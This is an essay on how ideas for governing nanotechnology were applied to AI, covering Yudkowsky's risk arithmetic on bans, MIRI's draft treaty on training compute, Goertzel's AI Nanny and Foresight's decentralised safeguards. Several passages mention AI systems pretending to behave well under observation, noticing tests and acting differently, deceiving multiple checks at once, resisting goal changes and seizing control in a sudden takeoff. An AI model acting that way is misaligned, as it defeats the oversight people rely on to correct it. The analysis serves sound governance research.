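Yudkowsky used a numerical example to show how fear of an existential risk, one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, can lead people to choose a greater one. The first option carries a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk and a supposed 5 per cent chance of avoiding risk entirely. The second carries a definite 20 per cent risk. People who find all such risks equally unacceptable may prefer the first option because it offers some hope of complete safety. But its total risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent, more than four times that of the second.

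He did not say which policies the figures stood for, but the first option resembles relinquishment and the second resembles building Friendly AI early. On that reading, if a ban has a chance *p* of succeeding, its total risk is (1 − *p*) × 90 per cent. This matches the 20 per cent risk of building first when *p* is about 78 per cent, so relinquishment is safer only if its chance of success is higher than that. More generally, the break-even chance is 1 − (risk of building first ÷ risk if a ban fails).

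| Risk of building first | Risk if a ban fails | Chance of success the ban needs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 78% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 33% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% |

Only the first row uses Yudkowsky's figures, and he made those up too. They illustrate how a small chance of complete safety can be a bad reason to accept a large danger. But whether relinquishment is such a case depends on whether a careful group could get the risk down to 20 per cent, and whether a failed ban would leave AI to someone far more careless.

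Like Foresight's argument about the 99.99 per cent ban, the example counts a temporary ban as a failure, even if researchers used the time to reduce the 90 per cent. On the other hand, a successful ban would leave other dangers, such as nanotechnology, in place. If these added up to a 10 per cent risk that a Friendly AI would have removed, the ban would need an 87.5 per cent chance of success.

### Hibbard's political objection

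In May 2003 Hibbard complained that the institute had left politics out. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" owned by companies and governments, which would set the AIs' goals to serve their own interests. Researchers with better intentions would work for these organisations, sell their ideas to them or see the state seize their work. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected government, could make the owners protect everyone's interests.

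Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was that somebody would do it by accident. He argued that a company trying to build an AI devoted to its profits would not understand the subject well enough to get the AI it wanted, so people fighting over an AI's values were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He also rejected what he saw as Hibbard's assumptions, including that an AI's power is proportional to the computing resources invested in it and that officials can tell whether a design is safe.

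Hibbard was right that large companies would build the most powerful systems. They do so with vast amounts of computing power, not by solving the problem of Friendliness. Yudkowsky's reply is still a good answer to the idea that selfish goals are the main danger, but it is a weak argument against regulation, since most safety regulators exist to prevent accidents.

In December 2005 Hibbard thought the institute's real plan was to develop AI before anyone else. He could not imagine it beating Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. Even if it did, he expected the government to take over the project, much as it had suppressed the work of George Davida, a computer scientist who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. If the institute instead campaigned to stop others from building AI, Hibbard thought it would probably lose the political argument because voters would gain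 so much from more intelligent machines.

### From an impossible ban to a difficult treaty

By 2008 Yudkowsky was sorting strategies by how many people had to cooperate. In his view, a single determined group could speed up a good technology. Slowing a dangerous one required a majority, and halting it tended to require unanimous cooperation, which he considered impossible. He thought raising $100 million would be far easier than bringing about global political change.

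He was less dismissive of legislation than he had been in 2001. He thought laws might be useful if AIs improved slowly and no single AI could cause a global catastrophe. They could require researchers to report their Friendliness strategies, or penalise researchers whose AIs did damage. But he considered sudden jumps in intelligence more likely. In that case, the first AI to make the jump might decide everyone's future, so one group would have to get Friendliness right before any other group built such an AI to lower standards.

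In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues again preferred Friendly AI to Joy's restrictions. They argued that a restrictive global treaty would be "difficult to enforce" because of AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it offered. In 2001 Yudkowsky had called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility". The 2010 paper also recommended research on international cooperation and on avoiding an arms race, which the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win.

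The institute, which became MIRI in 2013, still intended to solve the technical problem. In a strategy discussion published by MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness, so the mission was to "just go do it". He said MIRI did not have to build the AI itself, but whoever did would have to take safety seriously from the start. He had little hope that MIRI could find another project on the verge of disaster and make its AI safe by giving it research results.

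Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked Yudkowsky about systems assembled from learned parts, such as a visual system made by Google. Yudkowsky was willing to use some such parts in a Friendly AI, but he was much more pessimistic about adding a safe architecture to a powerful system that somebody had built without one. A MIRI colleague remarked that the fastest route to AGI was probably a large patchwork of machine learning and narrower programs. If Yudkowsky and his colleague were both right, the project most likely to finish first would also be one of the hardest to make safe.

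### Why MIRI now wants a halt

MIRI now says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment. Bourgon said MIRI made the change because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and had become more hopeful about politics.

By 2020, MIRI's leaders had concluded that the research programme they began in 2017 had largely failed. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were then more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. The public and policymakers also took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. At a US Senate forum that year, majority leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking participants how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

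Bourgon wrote that the policy efforts in the new strategy seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. His update includes the dissenting view that MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research, where it has more of an advantage.

Bourgon's reasons change the alternative against which a ban is judged, but they don't refute what Yudkowsky wrote about evasion in 2001. Yudkowsky's example included an option with only a 20 per cent risk. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) quotes the claim by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with techniques like today's. If building first is almost as deadly as a failed ban, as in the last row of the table, even a small chance of a successful ban is worth pursuing. The case for a halt therefore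 depends heavily on that high estimate of the risk, although a lower estimate could still justify a halt that was likely to work.

MIRI's governance researchers drafted a treaty to show what a halt would involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts with the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. It therefore proposes that the two countries form a coalition, attract others with security and access to permitted AI, and use sanctions or stronger measures against anyone who still tried to build superintelligence. The proposal answers Yudkowsky's point that there is no united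 "we" by having two powerful states create one, partly by force.

The treaty would forbid anyone to train an AI with more than 10^24 operations and would require approval and monitoring above 10^22. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing AI, but any collection of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

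Yudkowsky's old argument about cheaper computing is now one of the arguments for the halt. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^19 after ten years, which a single H100 could complete in less than a day. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and inspectors could no longer rely on watching data centres. Yudkowsky concluded in 2001 that a ban could not hold, whereas MIRI's researchers concluded that a ban must start soon and also cover research on better algorithms.

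The research ban is the hardest part to defend. Scher and colleagues thought it workable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. But officials would still have to separate forbidden research from ordinary computer science, and Drexler had expected negotiators to find no natural boundary between the two.

A halt avoids one of the 2001 objections to regulation, because inspectors can count chips and operations without knowing what makes an AI Friendly. But somebody has to decide when to end it. The draft suggests waiting until alignment researchers have solved such problems for years and broadly agree that their methods work. MIRI does not want to wait forever, so the proposal is more limited than Joy's relinquishment. Bourgon wrote that it would be an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. He acknowledged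 that regulators might struggle to recognise when it was safe to continue, and mentioned Soares's alternative of enhancing human intelligence first. In 2008 Yudkowsky did not expect useful enhancement to arrive before AI, but a halt lasting decades might leave time for it.

CRN's fear of oppression applies here too. Scher and colleagues admitted that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They considered the alternative more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence and managed to control it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology. Hibbard gave a similar warning about wealthy organisations, although MIRI's main fear is still that nobody would control a superintelligence.

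The agreement also needs enough political power to pass it, which selective support was meant to do without. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated in the conference version, published in July, that the political will did not yet exist. There have been some encouraging signs since. On its website, MIRI points to calls for a possible slowdown from heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees, around the time that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It has also collected Chinese statements, made since 2017, that express willingness to discuss global AI governance. In making these statements, neither the companies nor the Chinese government agreed to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

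## Writers who applied the nanotechnology proposals to AI

A few writers outside MIRI had been applying ideas about governing nanotechnology to AI since the 1990s, though MIRI itself did not campaign for a treaty until the 2020s. Mark Gubrud and James Hughes wanted the same international institutions to control both technologies. J. Storrs Hall and Ben Goertzel suggested that AI could do the institutions' work. Drexler and some of his Foresight colleagues reused the design principle of dividing dangerous abilities among many parts so that no single part could dominate.

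### One set of agencies for both technologies

Gubrud asked for a single international security system in 1997. Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, worked out in more detail how one might operate. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) shared Joy's fears but rejected relinquishment. He thought governments would never give up technologies with so many peaceful uses, and that a ban would also stop research on defences. He welcomed voluntary codes mainly because they might gain time.

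Hughes wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories in every country, backed by sanctions and ultimately military force. His closest precedent was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which accepts peaceful nuclear power while investigating suspected weapons programmes. He called its progress slight, but thought no other arms control effort had done better with technologies that have both peaceful and military uses.

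The agencies would look for each danger differently. Satellites would detect the heat of escaped replicators, as Freitas had suggested. Machines that make DNA would carry electronic locators and be programmed not to produce known pathogens. For AI, Hughes wanted the groups that fight computer viruses to work with police and military cyber units, watching the internet for "self-willed" programs. He thought the idea of an AI "facility" was irrelevant, but developers of the most capable models now depend on large data centres, so inspectors would have more to look for than he expected. He also worried that a mind might emerge unplanned from the world's networks, whereas companies have built powerful AI deliberately.

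Hughes could cite two proposals for building safeguards into nanotechnology itself: the Foresight Guidelines' replicators that need special materials, and Phoenix and Treder's locked nanofactory. The only equivalent he had for AI was Asimov's laws, and he expected fixed moral rules to work about as well on a learning machine as moral education does on people. He hoped designers could add failsafes but did not describe any.

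The Guidelines had left open who would pay for defences. Hughes proposed taxing the companies that profit from these technologies to fund research on safe design and countermeasures, because no private customer will spend much to prevent a disaster that may never happen.

Hughes admitted that the agencies he proposed might sound as unrealistic as relinquishment, but he answered that politics often changes unexpectedly, as when the Soviet Union collapsed. Such surprises show that politics is hard to predict, but they don't make it likely that states will open their military laboratories to inspectors.

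### What CRN's task force heard about AI

CRN designed its world administration for molecular manufacturing, not AI, but the first essays from its task force included one on AI by Hall, a computer scientist who also worked on nanotechnology. In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, Hall (2006) thought runaway AI might well be the first of the big problems to arrive, because it did not require molecular manufacturing.

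Hall started from the price of computing. Estimates of the power needed to match a human brain ranged from 10 to 10,000 teraops (trillions of operations a second). By his projection, $1 million bought 1 teraop in 2000 and would buy 1,000 in 2010, which implies about 60 in 2006. A company could therefore already afford a machine within the estimated range, if anyone knew how to program it. He expected companies to use the first strong AIs as managers, and to make them competitive before worrying about ethics.

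Hall doubted that fixed rules would constrain a system that could learn and modify itself. He compared such systems to children, who lie and cheat as much as they can until other people stop them. He thought AIs would need a similar upbringing, under constant observation, so that behaving well took less effort than pretending to. This might work as long as the observers could still detect the pretence. Hall recognised that governments would have to become more intelligent to keep up.

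Hall also distrusted central control. Governments killed more than 200 million people in the twentieth century by his count, and most of those governments answered to one person or a small group. He wanted the AIs to be supervised by institutions that respond to signals from millions of people. CRN shared his fear of oppression but had proposed a single worldwide authority, and Hall's essay gives reasons to be wary of one.

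### AI as the adult

About three years later, in *Nanotech and AI*, a post for the Foresight Institute, Hall reversed the comparison with children. He considered the complaint that giving humanity powerful technology is like giving loaded guns to children, and partly agreed. He said politicians had turned nuclear physics into weapons when it could have supplied clean energy for everyone, and that the world could similarly end up with "nano-weapons but no nanofactories". But he thought that with AI, unlike any earlier technology, people could give the children "an adult".

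It mattered to this idea that AI arrive before nanotechnology. Hall guessed that real AI was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade after that, so the AI, as the adult, would arrive first. Yudkowsky had wanted the same order since 2001. Hall added the condition that people build the AI properly, but the post does not explain how the cheating children of his 2006 essay would grow into an adult that everyone could trust.

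### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel, who had endorsed *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, described a guardian in much more detail. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed an AI that would protect people from dangerous technology while they worked out how to create a good singularity. It would have:

- intelligence above the human level, perhaps by as much as humans exceed apes
- access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots
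- a duty to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- a duty to stop anyone developing technology that threatened its other goals
- strong inhibitions against changing its goals, quickly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose
- a duty to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

Goertzel argued that nobody could halt technological progress, that causing a given amount of destruction was getting cheaper and easier, and that human regulators could not keep up. He also thought that a permanent restriction on technology would be undesirable and that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a Friendly AI of vastly superhuman intelligence. His view of the danger was close to CRN's, but in his proposal a machine would police the world. He thought that even the selective relinquishment Kurzweil favoured would need a Nanny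 to enforce it.

Yudkowsky's Sysop would also have replaced human institutions, but with no limit on its intelligence and no fixed date for stepping down. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel (2012) named nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI among the threats a Nanny might guard against. He also considered a version designed to prevent a singularity forever.

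Installing a Nanny would take either cooperation among the most powerful governments or what Goertzel called "a proactive assertion of power" by one group acting without everyone else's permission. The second route is hard to reconcile with the Nanny's goal of refusing to do what most people oppose, since its builders might have ignored majority opposition when they switched it on.

Another objection is that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems as building a Friendly AI. The Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI* attributes this argument to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Goertzel answered a similar complaint by saying that a Nanny need not preserve its goals while repeatedly rewriting itself. That removes one hard problem, but the Nanny would still need the right goals from the start, because it would control the robots and resist having its goals changed.

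Goertzel conceded that he had no perfect way to correct a Nanny whose goals were slightly wrong. He wanted it to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood, although it might misunderstand that instruction too. Asked how it would notice someone building a more intelligent rival, he compared the Nanny to a clever person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison also suggests that people could do little if the Nanny were mistaken.

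Goertzel also had to answer the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that advanced AIs would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Goertzel thought this applied mainly to AIs competing with others of similar strength, and the Nanny would have no such competitors. But Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) explain in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that the argument rests on extra resources being useful for nearly any goal. A Nanny without rivals could still use more cameras and robots, since its job would be to prevent threats.

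### Why Goertzel and Pitt expected a ban to fail

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) considered it unlikely that governments would restrict AGI research directly, either before or after an "AGI Sputnik moment", their term for an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that human-level AGI was close.

Before that moment, officials would have trouble saying what to ban. Search engines, trading programs and military planning software were all useful, and any of them might contribute to AGI. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests to distinguish progress towards AGI from ordinary AI, but reached no definite conclusion. After that moment, AGI would look so valuable that some countries would refuse to give it up, and research would move faster than diplomats could. Secret AGI work would also be harder to detect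 than a nuclear test. If many states violated a ban, it could leave the lead to those least concerned with ethics.

Drexler had made much the same case in 1986. Writers applied these arguments against restriction to AI more easily than they applied any proposal for restriction. The arguments are weaker against rules based on something measurable, such as the limit on training operations in MIRI's recent draft treaty.

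Goertzel and Pitt also looked for a case in which advanced economies had slowed a broadly useful, loosely defined technology because of speculative long-term risks. The closest they found was nuclear power, which differs in that it is easy to define, belongs to one industry and has immediate risks. They recommended developing AGI sooner, together with a theory of its ethics, before better hardware allowed careless groups to build it by brute force.

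Their pessimism about treaties makes the Nanny harder to defend. If governments can't cooperate well enough to restrict AGI, they are unlikely to agree on a machine that would police them all, which leaves the option of one group imposing it.

### Foresight's decentralised alternative

Foresight produced the fullest joint treatment of the two technologies, *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann wrote it in about 2017, after a colloquium on catastrophic risk at the University of California, Los Angeles. They wanted to reduce the dangers of both technologies without giving any person, state or machine central control. Christine Peterson and Mark Miller had attended the 1999 Monterey workshop. Three other workshop participants, Reynolds, Bennett and Jones, commented on the paper, as did Yudkowsky.

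These writers began by pairing each distant danger with a nearer one. Biotechnology uses a limited range of molecular machines, so a world that could stop every nanotechnological attack could also stop biological ones. Likewise, a world safe from AGI would have to be safe from ordinary hacking. This is a good reason to start with today's problems, where people can learn from experience, but solving them may not be enough, since an AGI might do harm without hacking.

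Peterson and colleagues thought detecting secret nanotechnological weapons would require about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state conducts. They expected a government to abuse such a system. If everyone could watch everyone else, as the writer David Brin had suggested, people could restrain the abuse but would lose their privacy. They preferred an automated network that conceals what it observes, even from the people who run it, until something sets off a tripwire that everyone has agreed on.

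Their precedent was ThinThread, an experimental programme at the US National Security Agency. It encrypted data about individuals, which the agency could read only if a judge found probable cause to link the person to serious crime. The programme ended just before the attacks of September 2001, and a similar system without those protections eventually replaced it. So engineers can build surveillance that protects privacy, but an agency under pressure may not use it.

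For nanotechnology, the network would be part of an active shield. In 1986, Drexler had expected the leading force to deploy the shield. Peterson and colleagues wanted its designers to work in the open and all the major powers to switch it on together, so that nobody had to trust a leader. The watchers would also monitor each other and act against any that malfunctioned.

They expected people to be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before anyone could build it, which would allow time to design the shield. But the same preparation would make a first strike more tempting, because a country that became able to build the machines slightly ahead of its rivals might attack for fear of being attacked first. "We see no simple answer to this challenge," they wrote. Once running, the shield would hold an effective monopoly of force, so it would need one set of rules even though ownership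 of the watchers would be spread out. They did not work out who would write those rules or how people could change them.

### Many AIs instead of one

Peterson and colleagues applied the same principle to AGI. They argued that civilisation, made up of people, companies, states and computers, is already a superintelligence because it can solve problems that no individual could. It has no single goal. Its members mostly deal with each other voluntarily, usually only when they expect to benefit. If AGIs arrived gradually, they could join this system as new participants with many different owners and purposes.

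They therefore opposed the plan, associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to give one dominant AI the right goals. The AI's designers would have to settle what people want or ought to want, which philosophers have disputed for thousands of years. The plan also returns to the old political question of who should rule, although constitutional government had made progress when people asked whether anyone needed to rule alone. In 2001, Yudkowsky had considered the alternative of many independent superintelligences and thought that one would eventually attack.

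The hardest case for their approach is a sudden takeoff, in which one AGI outstrips everything else before the others can respond. They agreed with Bostrom that this was more likely than a gradual takeoff. They argued that anyone able to choose the first AGI's goals should also be able to stop it taking over, and could distribute the technology widely instead. But a company or government with a decisive lead would have to be willing to give up that lead, and the new owners would have to stay evenly matched. Goertzel and Pitt, who also favoured a community of AGIs, admitted that such a community offers no protection if one member suddenly improves itself far beyond the rest.

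Peterson and colleagues took the US Constitution as a model because its drafters tried to prevent tyranny rather than design a perfect state. They judged that it had kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years. That judgment is generous, because slavery was legal for more than seventy of those years. The Constitution's checks and balances protected groups that already had some power much better than people who had none. Humans among far more capable AIs could also end up without power.

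The paper offers two ways to strengthen that position. One is secure computing, because rules can restrain an AI only if it can't break into the systems that enforce them. Peterson and colleagues favoured capability-based security, which gives each program only the permissions it needs for its task. Researchers had known most of the necessary methods since the 1960s and 1970s. The best example was seL4, an operating system core whose security had been mathematically proved. Such a proof holds no matter how intelligent the attacker is, so people could finish the work before AGI exists.

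A proof about software still depends on the hardware working as described, and a manufacturer might have added a hidden trap door. Cost is a larger obstacle. Peterson and colleagues thought developers would reject a security measure that cost even 3 per cent more. The trustworthy chips they proposed would perform at least ten times worse than ordinary ones, and running programs on the Ethereum blockchain would be at least ten thousand times worse again. They hoped secure systems could develop alongside insecure ones and gradually replace them, as personal computers had displaced mainframes.

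They also recommended combining six imperfect checks: selecting an AI carefully, inspecting its workings, limiting its permissions, explaining requests clearly, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the results. If each check independently missed 30 per cent of dangerous actions, all six would miss about 0.07 per cent. The figure would be much higher if one deception could defeat several checks, which a capable AI might attempt.

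Peterson and colleagues also proposed a financial safeguard, because people with only their labour to sell would have nothing to trade once AGI could do every job better. They revived Drexler's 1986 proposal for an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone then alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Trusts would hold most of each share and release it gradually, so that inexperienced owners could not lose everything at once. Yudkowsky had imagined his Sysop making a similar offer. The proposal is easier to accept than redistribution because nobody would have to give up existing property, but they acknowledged that nobody knew how to define an equal share. The shares would also be worthless unless the AIs respected people's ownership of them.

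### Drexler's AI services

Drexler, too, came to favour many limited AIs over one general agent. In a talk at EA Global (2018), a conference of the effective altruism movement, he described "comprehensive AI services". Developers would keep adding systems for particular tasks until together they could do everything people expect of an AGI. One of the services would be developing new services, so AI could speed up AI development without any system having to rewrite itself.

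This closely resembles the argument Drexler and Phoenix had made in 2004 for nanofactories over free-living replicators. Both times, Drexler kept the rapid growth but split the self-contained system that people feared into interdependent parts. He had also described an "Agora" of many simple programs in 1986, so he may have been developing that older idea rather than copying the nanofactory.

The nanofactory was also supposed to be more efficient than the design it replaced, but AI services may not have that advantage. AI companies have found that customers will pay for general-purpose agents that can carry out long tasks on their own. Developers can still build such agents out of separate services, but they have a commercial reason to give the agents the independence that Drexler wanted to avoid.

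### How common such borrowing was

Hughes is the clearest case of direct borrowing, since he cited the Foresight Guidelines and CRN's proposal for a locked factory in a plan that also covered AI. The connection is looser for other writers. Peterson and Miller had helped draft the Guidelines, but their paper cites *Engines of Creation* and not the Guidelines or CRN. They may have decided that the rules did not suit AI, or simply become more interested in computer security.

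A similar proposal can also arise independently. *Publish AI Research Guidelines*, a suggestion on the discussion site LessWrong, urged the Singularity Institute to recommend which lines of AI research to pursue, arguing that researchers would change direction more readily than quit. The post also raises the question of whether to name the most dangerous lines of work, since a warning might also attract people to them. It mentions neither nanotechnology nor the guidelines the institute had written in 2001. One reader replied that the Future of Humanity Institute was believed to be working on something similar.

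By the mid-2010s, regulation had become a more respectable idea even among people close to MIRI. Sotala, who worked there, and Yampolskiy listed it among the most promising responses to AGI risk in the medium term. They credited Gubrud with introducing the term AGI, but this does not show that nanotechnology inspired their view of regulation.

The published examples are therefore few, and most come from people who already knew each other. Members of this circle did much of their arguing at Foresight's gatherings and on mailing lists, so they may have made other proposals in conversation that they never published.

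Foresight continued to work on both technologies. It held a strategy meeting on AGI in 2018, which led to a white paper on coordination between the great powers. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2020) included contributors from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Partnership on AI, so the discussion had spread well beyond the nanotechnologists. It describes Foresight's focus as AI, cybersecurity and molecular machine nanotechnology, and its method as selectively advancing beneficial technologies, which is close to the policy Yudkowsky had called selective support.

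## Whether nanotechnology is a sound model for governing AI

People who applied ideas from nanotechnology to AI assumed that the two were alike in the ways that mattered. One technology can be a model for governing another if they share the features that make a rule work. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium because nobody can build a bomb without one or the other. Their method suits another technology only if that technology also depends on something scarce that inspectors can find. Politics matters too, since governments accepted nuclear controls after seeing what the bomb had done to Hiroshima. Somebody should also have tried the rule already, because even a close resemblance between two technologies gives no evidence that an untested rule works.

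A looser comparison can still be useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that many used that history as a source of deterrence theories, mistakes to avoid, or examples of very radical plans that governments had once seriously discussed, rather than as a template. These uses require some similarity between the technologies, but much less than copying an institution would.

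### Six points of comparison

In 2001 the comparison was closer than it is now, because neither assemblers nor AGI existed and writers on both had to guess at the design. Once Drexler came to prefer nanofactories to free-living replicators, many of the rules for replicators lost their purpose before anyone could apply them. The Singularity Institute also guessed at a design, assuming that programmers would give an AI an explicit supergoal. Companies instead train their models on enormous amounts of data and adjust the behaviour afterwards. Now that powerful models exist, people can test a rule on them and change it if it fails.

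Another difference is that an AI model can be copied faster than a nanofactory could, but a thief's capacity to use the copies grows more slowly. A nanofactory would need hours, power and raw material to make another, whereas an AI model is a file. If a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training, also called weights) and each takes up one byte, a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second can copy it in under 15 minutes. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear technology, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. But copying a model does not copy the chips needed to run it. A thief could soon turn one stolen nanofactory into a thousand working ones, while a thousand copies of a model on one server can do little more than a single copy.

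AI's need for chips is probably the most important difference for policy. A nanofactory would run on common elements such as carbon, so Drexler and Reynolds had good reason to doubt that inspectors would find anything distinctive. The largest AI models require many advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Drexler's case against a verifiable ban covered both technologies, but it has held up much better for nanotechnology, though it still applies to small AI models.

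It is hard to say whether nanotechnology or AI is easier to monitor. The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a sudden jump in dangerous nanotechnology was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone following the field closely, unless a government had a secret programme. They disagreed about how plausible such a programme was. AI companies advertise their products and build data centres that are hard to hide. But finding a data centre does not reveal what the models inside it can do, and a company can use a new model for months before announcing it.

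A nanofactory makes what its owner orders, so CRN could concentrate on the owner. An AI agent chooses many of its own steps, and it may choose some that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Restrictions therefore have to constrain the AI as well as its user, and nanotechnology is least helpful as a model for this problem. One real concern is that an AI could notice it was being tested and behave better until the test was over, which even a runaway replicator would not do.

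The last difference is that AI companies have large revenues, while molecular manufacturing had almost no industry to resist rules or pay for them. AI companies can afford safety tests and inspections, but a rule that delays a product may cost them a great deal, and they can lobby against it. They also have customers and property, which gives governments leverage over them that Foresight never had over a hypothetical builder of assemblers.

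### How official policy left molecular manufacturing behind

Governments started spending heavily on nanotechnology just as the public began to hear about its dangers. *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 1* (McCray, 2013) describes a Michael Crichton novel that combined a greedy company, lax regulation and military use. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified food, published a hostile report called *The Big Down*. People in the field feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified food. Official programmes increasingly dealt with materials that companies could already make and whether they were toxic.

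Meanwhile, scientists disputed whether assemblers could work at all. The best-known critic, Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. They would be made of atoms, so too few would fit around a reaction, and the atoms they picked up would stick to them. Drexler replied in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003 that his machines needed no such fingers, just as the ribosomes in living cells build proteins without them. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and cannot make materials like steel. Drexler said that his factories would copy biology less closely, moving molecules mechanically and without a liquid.

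The exchange did not settle the question. Nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that it had, including Richard Jones, a physicist sceptical of Drexler's route to advanced machines. This was partly because the two sides often had different machines in mind. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive in 2004, but its criticism seemed to concern free-moving assemblers, and Open Philanthropy could not tell how much of it applied to nanofactories.

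Congress asked the National Research Council whether molecules could assemble themselves into useful products. The council's 2006 review found that they could form materials and simple devices, as water molecules form ice. Complicated products are harder because simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes. If each part has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being put in the wrong place, a product with ten parts will be perfect 99 per cent of the time, but one with 10,000 parts almost never will.

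The committee also considered machines like Drexler's, which would put each molecule in place deliberately. To make large objects cheaply, they would have to work very fast, make hardly any errors and waste almost no energy. The committee concluded that nobody could yet predict reliably how well such machines would perform, though it did not identify a specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. It placed his work in the same tradition as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and modern studies of space elevators. A rocket first put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, while nobody has built a space elevator.

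The review recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to something researchers could demonstrate, but little came of this. In 2015 the US government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for its nanotechnology programme, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort on molecular manufacturing anywhere. Foresight's revenue in 2013 was about $814,000.

### What an untried rule can teach

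No government created CRN's international administration or Rothblatt's IntelRep, and nobody has built a locked nanofactory whose security could be tested. The forty years without grey goo since *Engines of Creation* are therefore no evidence that any of the safeguards work. Nobody has had a replicator, so none could have escaped, however good or bad the rules were.

The lack of adoption is not evidence that the institutions would have failed, either. It does suggest that a few people with little money will struggle to persuade governments to share power over a machine that may be impossible to build. That was a useful warning for anyone who wanted a treaty on AGI in 2001, but it is less relevant now that officials use AI themselves.

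Open Philanthropy doubted that policy research would achieve much until scientists agreed more about whether and when molecular manufacturing could work, and thought it might be better to wait until then. Waiting is reasonable if people would see the technology coming in time, as Open Philanthropy's interviewees expected, but not if the last stage of development would be as quick as CRN feared.

Umbrello and Baum described the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, before careers and companies depend on it, but that is also when people know least about what it will do. They therefore thought early analysis was valuable, even if much of it turned out to be wrong.

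According to Open Philanthropy, many specialists in responsible innovation saw the dispute between Drexler and Smalley as a warning against focusing on technologies of the distant future. But AGI also seemed distant to most people in 2001, so a rule of ignoring distant technologies would have excluded it. By 2015 AI had at least two published agendas for technical safety research, while Drexler knew of none for molecular manufacturing.

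Umbrello and Baum asked whether the technology would be good for society if it arrived. They considered its effects on wealth, the environment, war, surveillance, AI and space travel, but did not quantify them. They expected the largest benefit to be environmental, from cheap solar panels and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Countries might also give up nuclear weapons if precision weapons became cheap. They expected the main harms to come from violence by small groups and from faster computers, which could leave people less time to train an AI to behave well before it became far more intelligent than humans.

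They leaned towards thinking the benefits were larger but drew no definite conclusion, since a high enough risk from AI or violent groups would reverse the answer. Their estimate also looks different now that solar panels have become cheap without molecular manufacturing and advanced AI is much less speculative than it was in 2018. Their firmest recommendation was that anyone who pursued the research should develop ways of governing it at the same time.

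They also questioned the argument for developing AI before nanotechnology, which both Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made. They thought it assumed that nanotechnology would do more harm than good without an AI to guide it. The argument doesn't need that assumption, because a technology can be beneficial overall and still carry a risk worth reducing before it arrives, although waiting would postpone the benefits.

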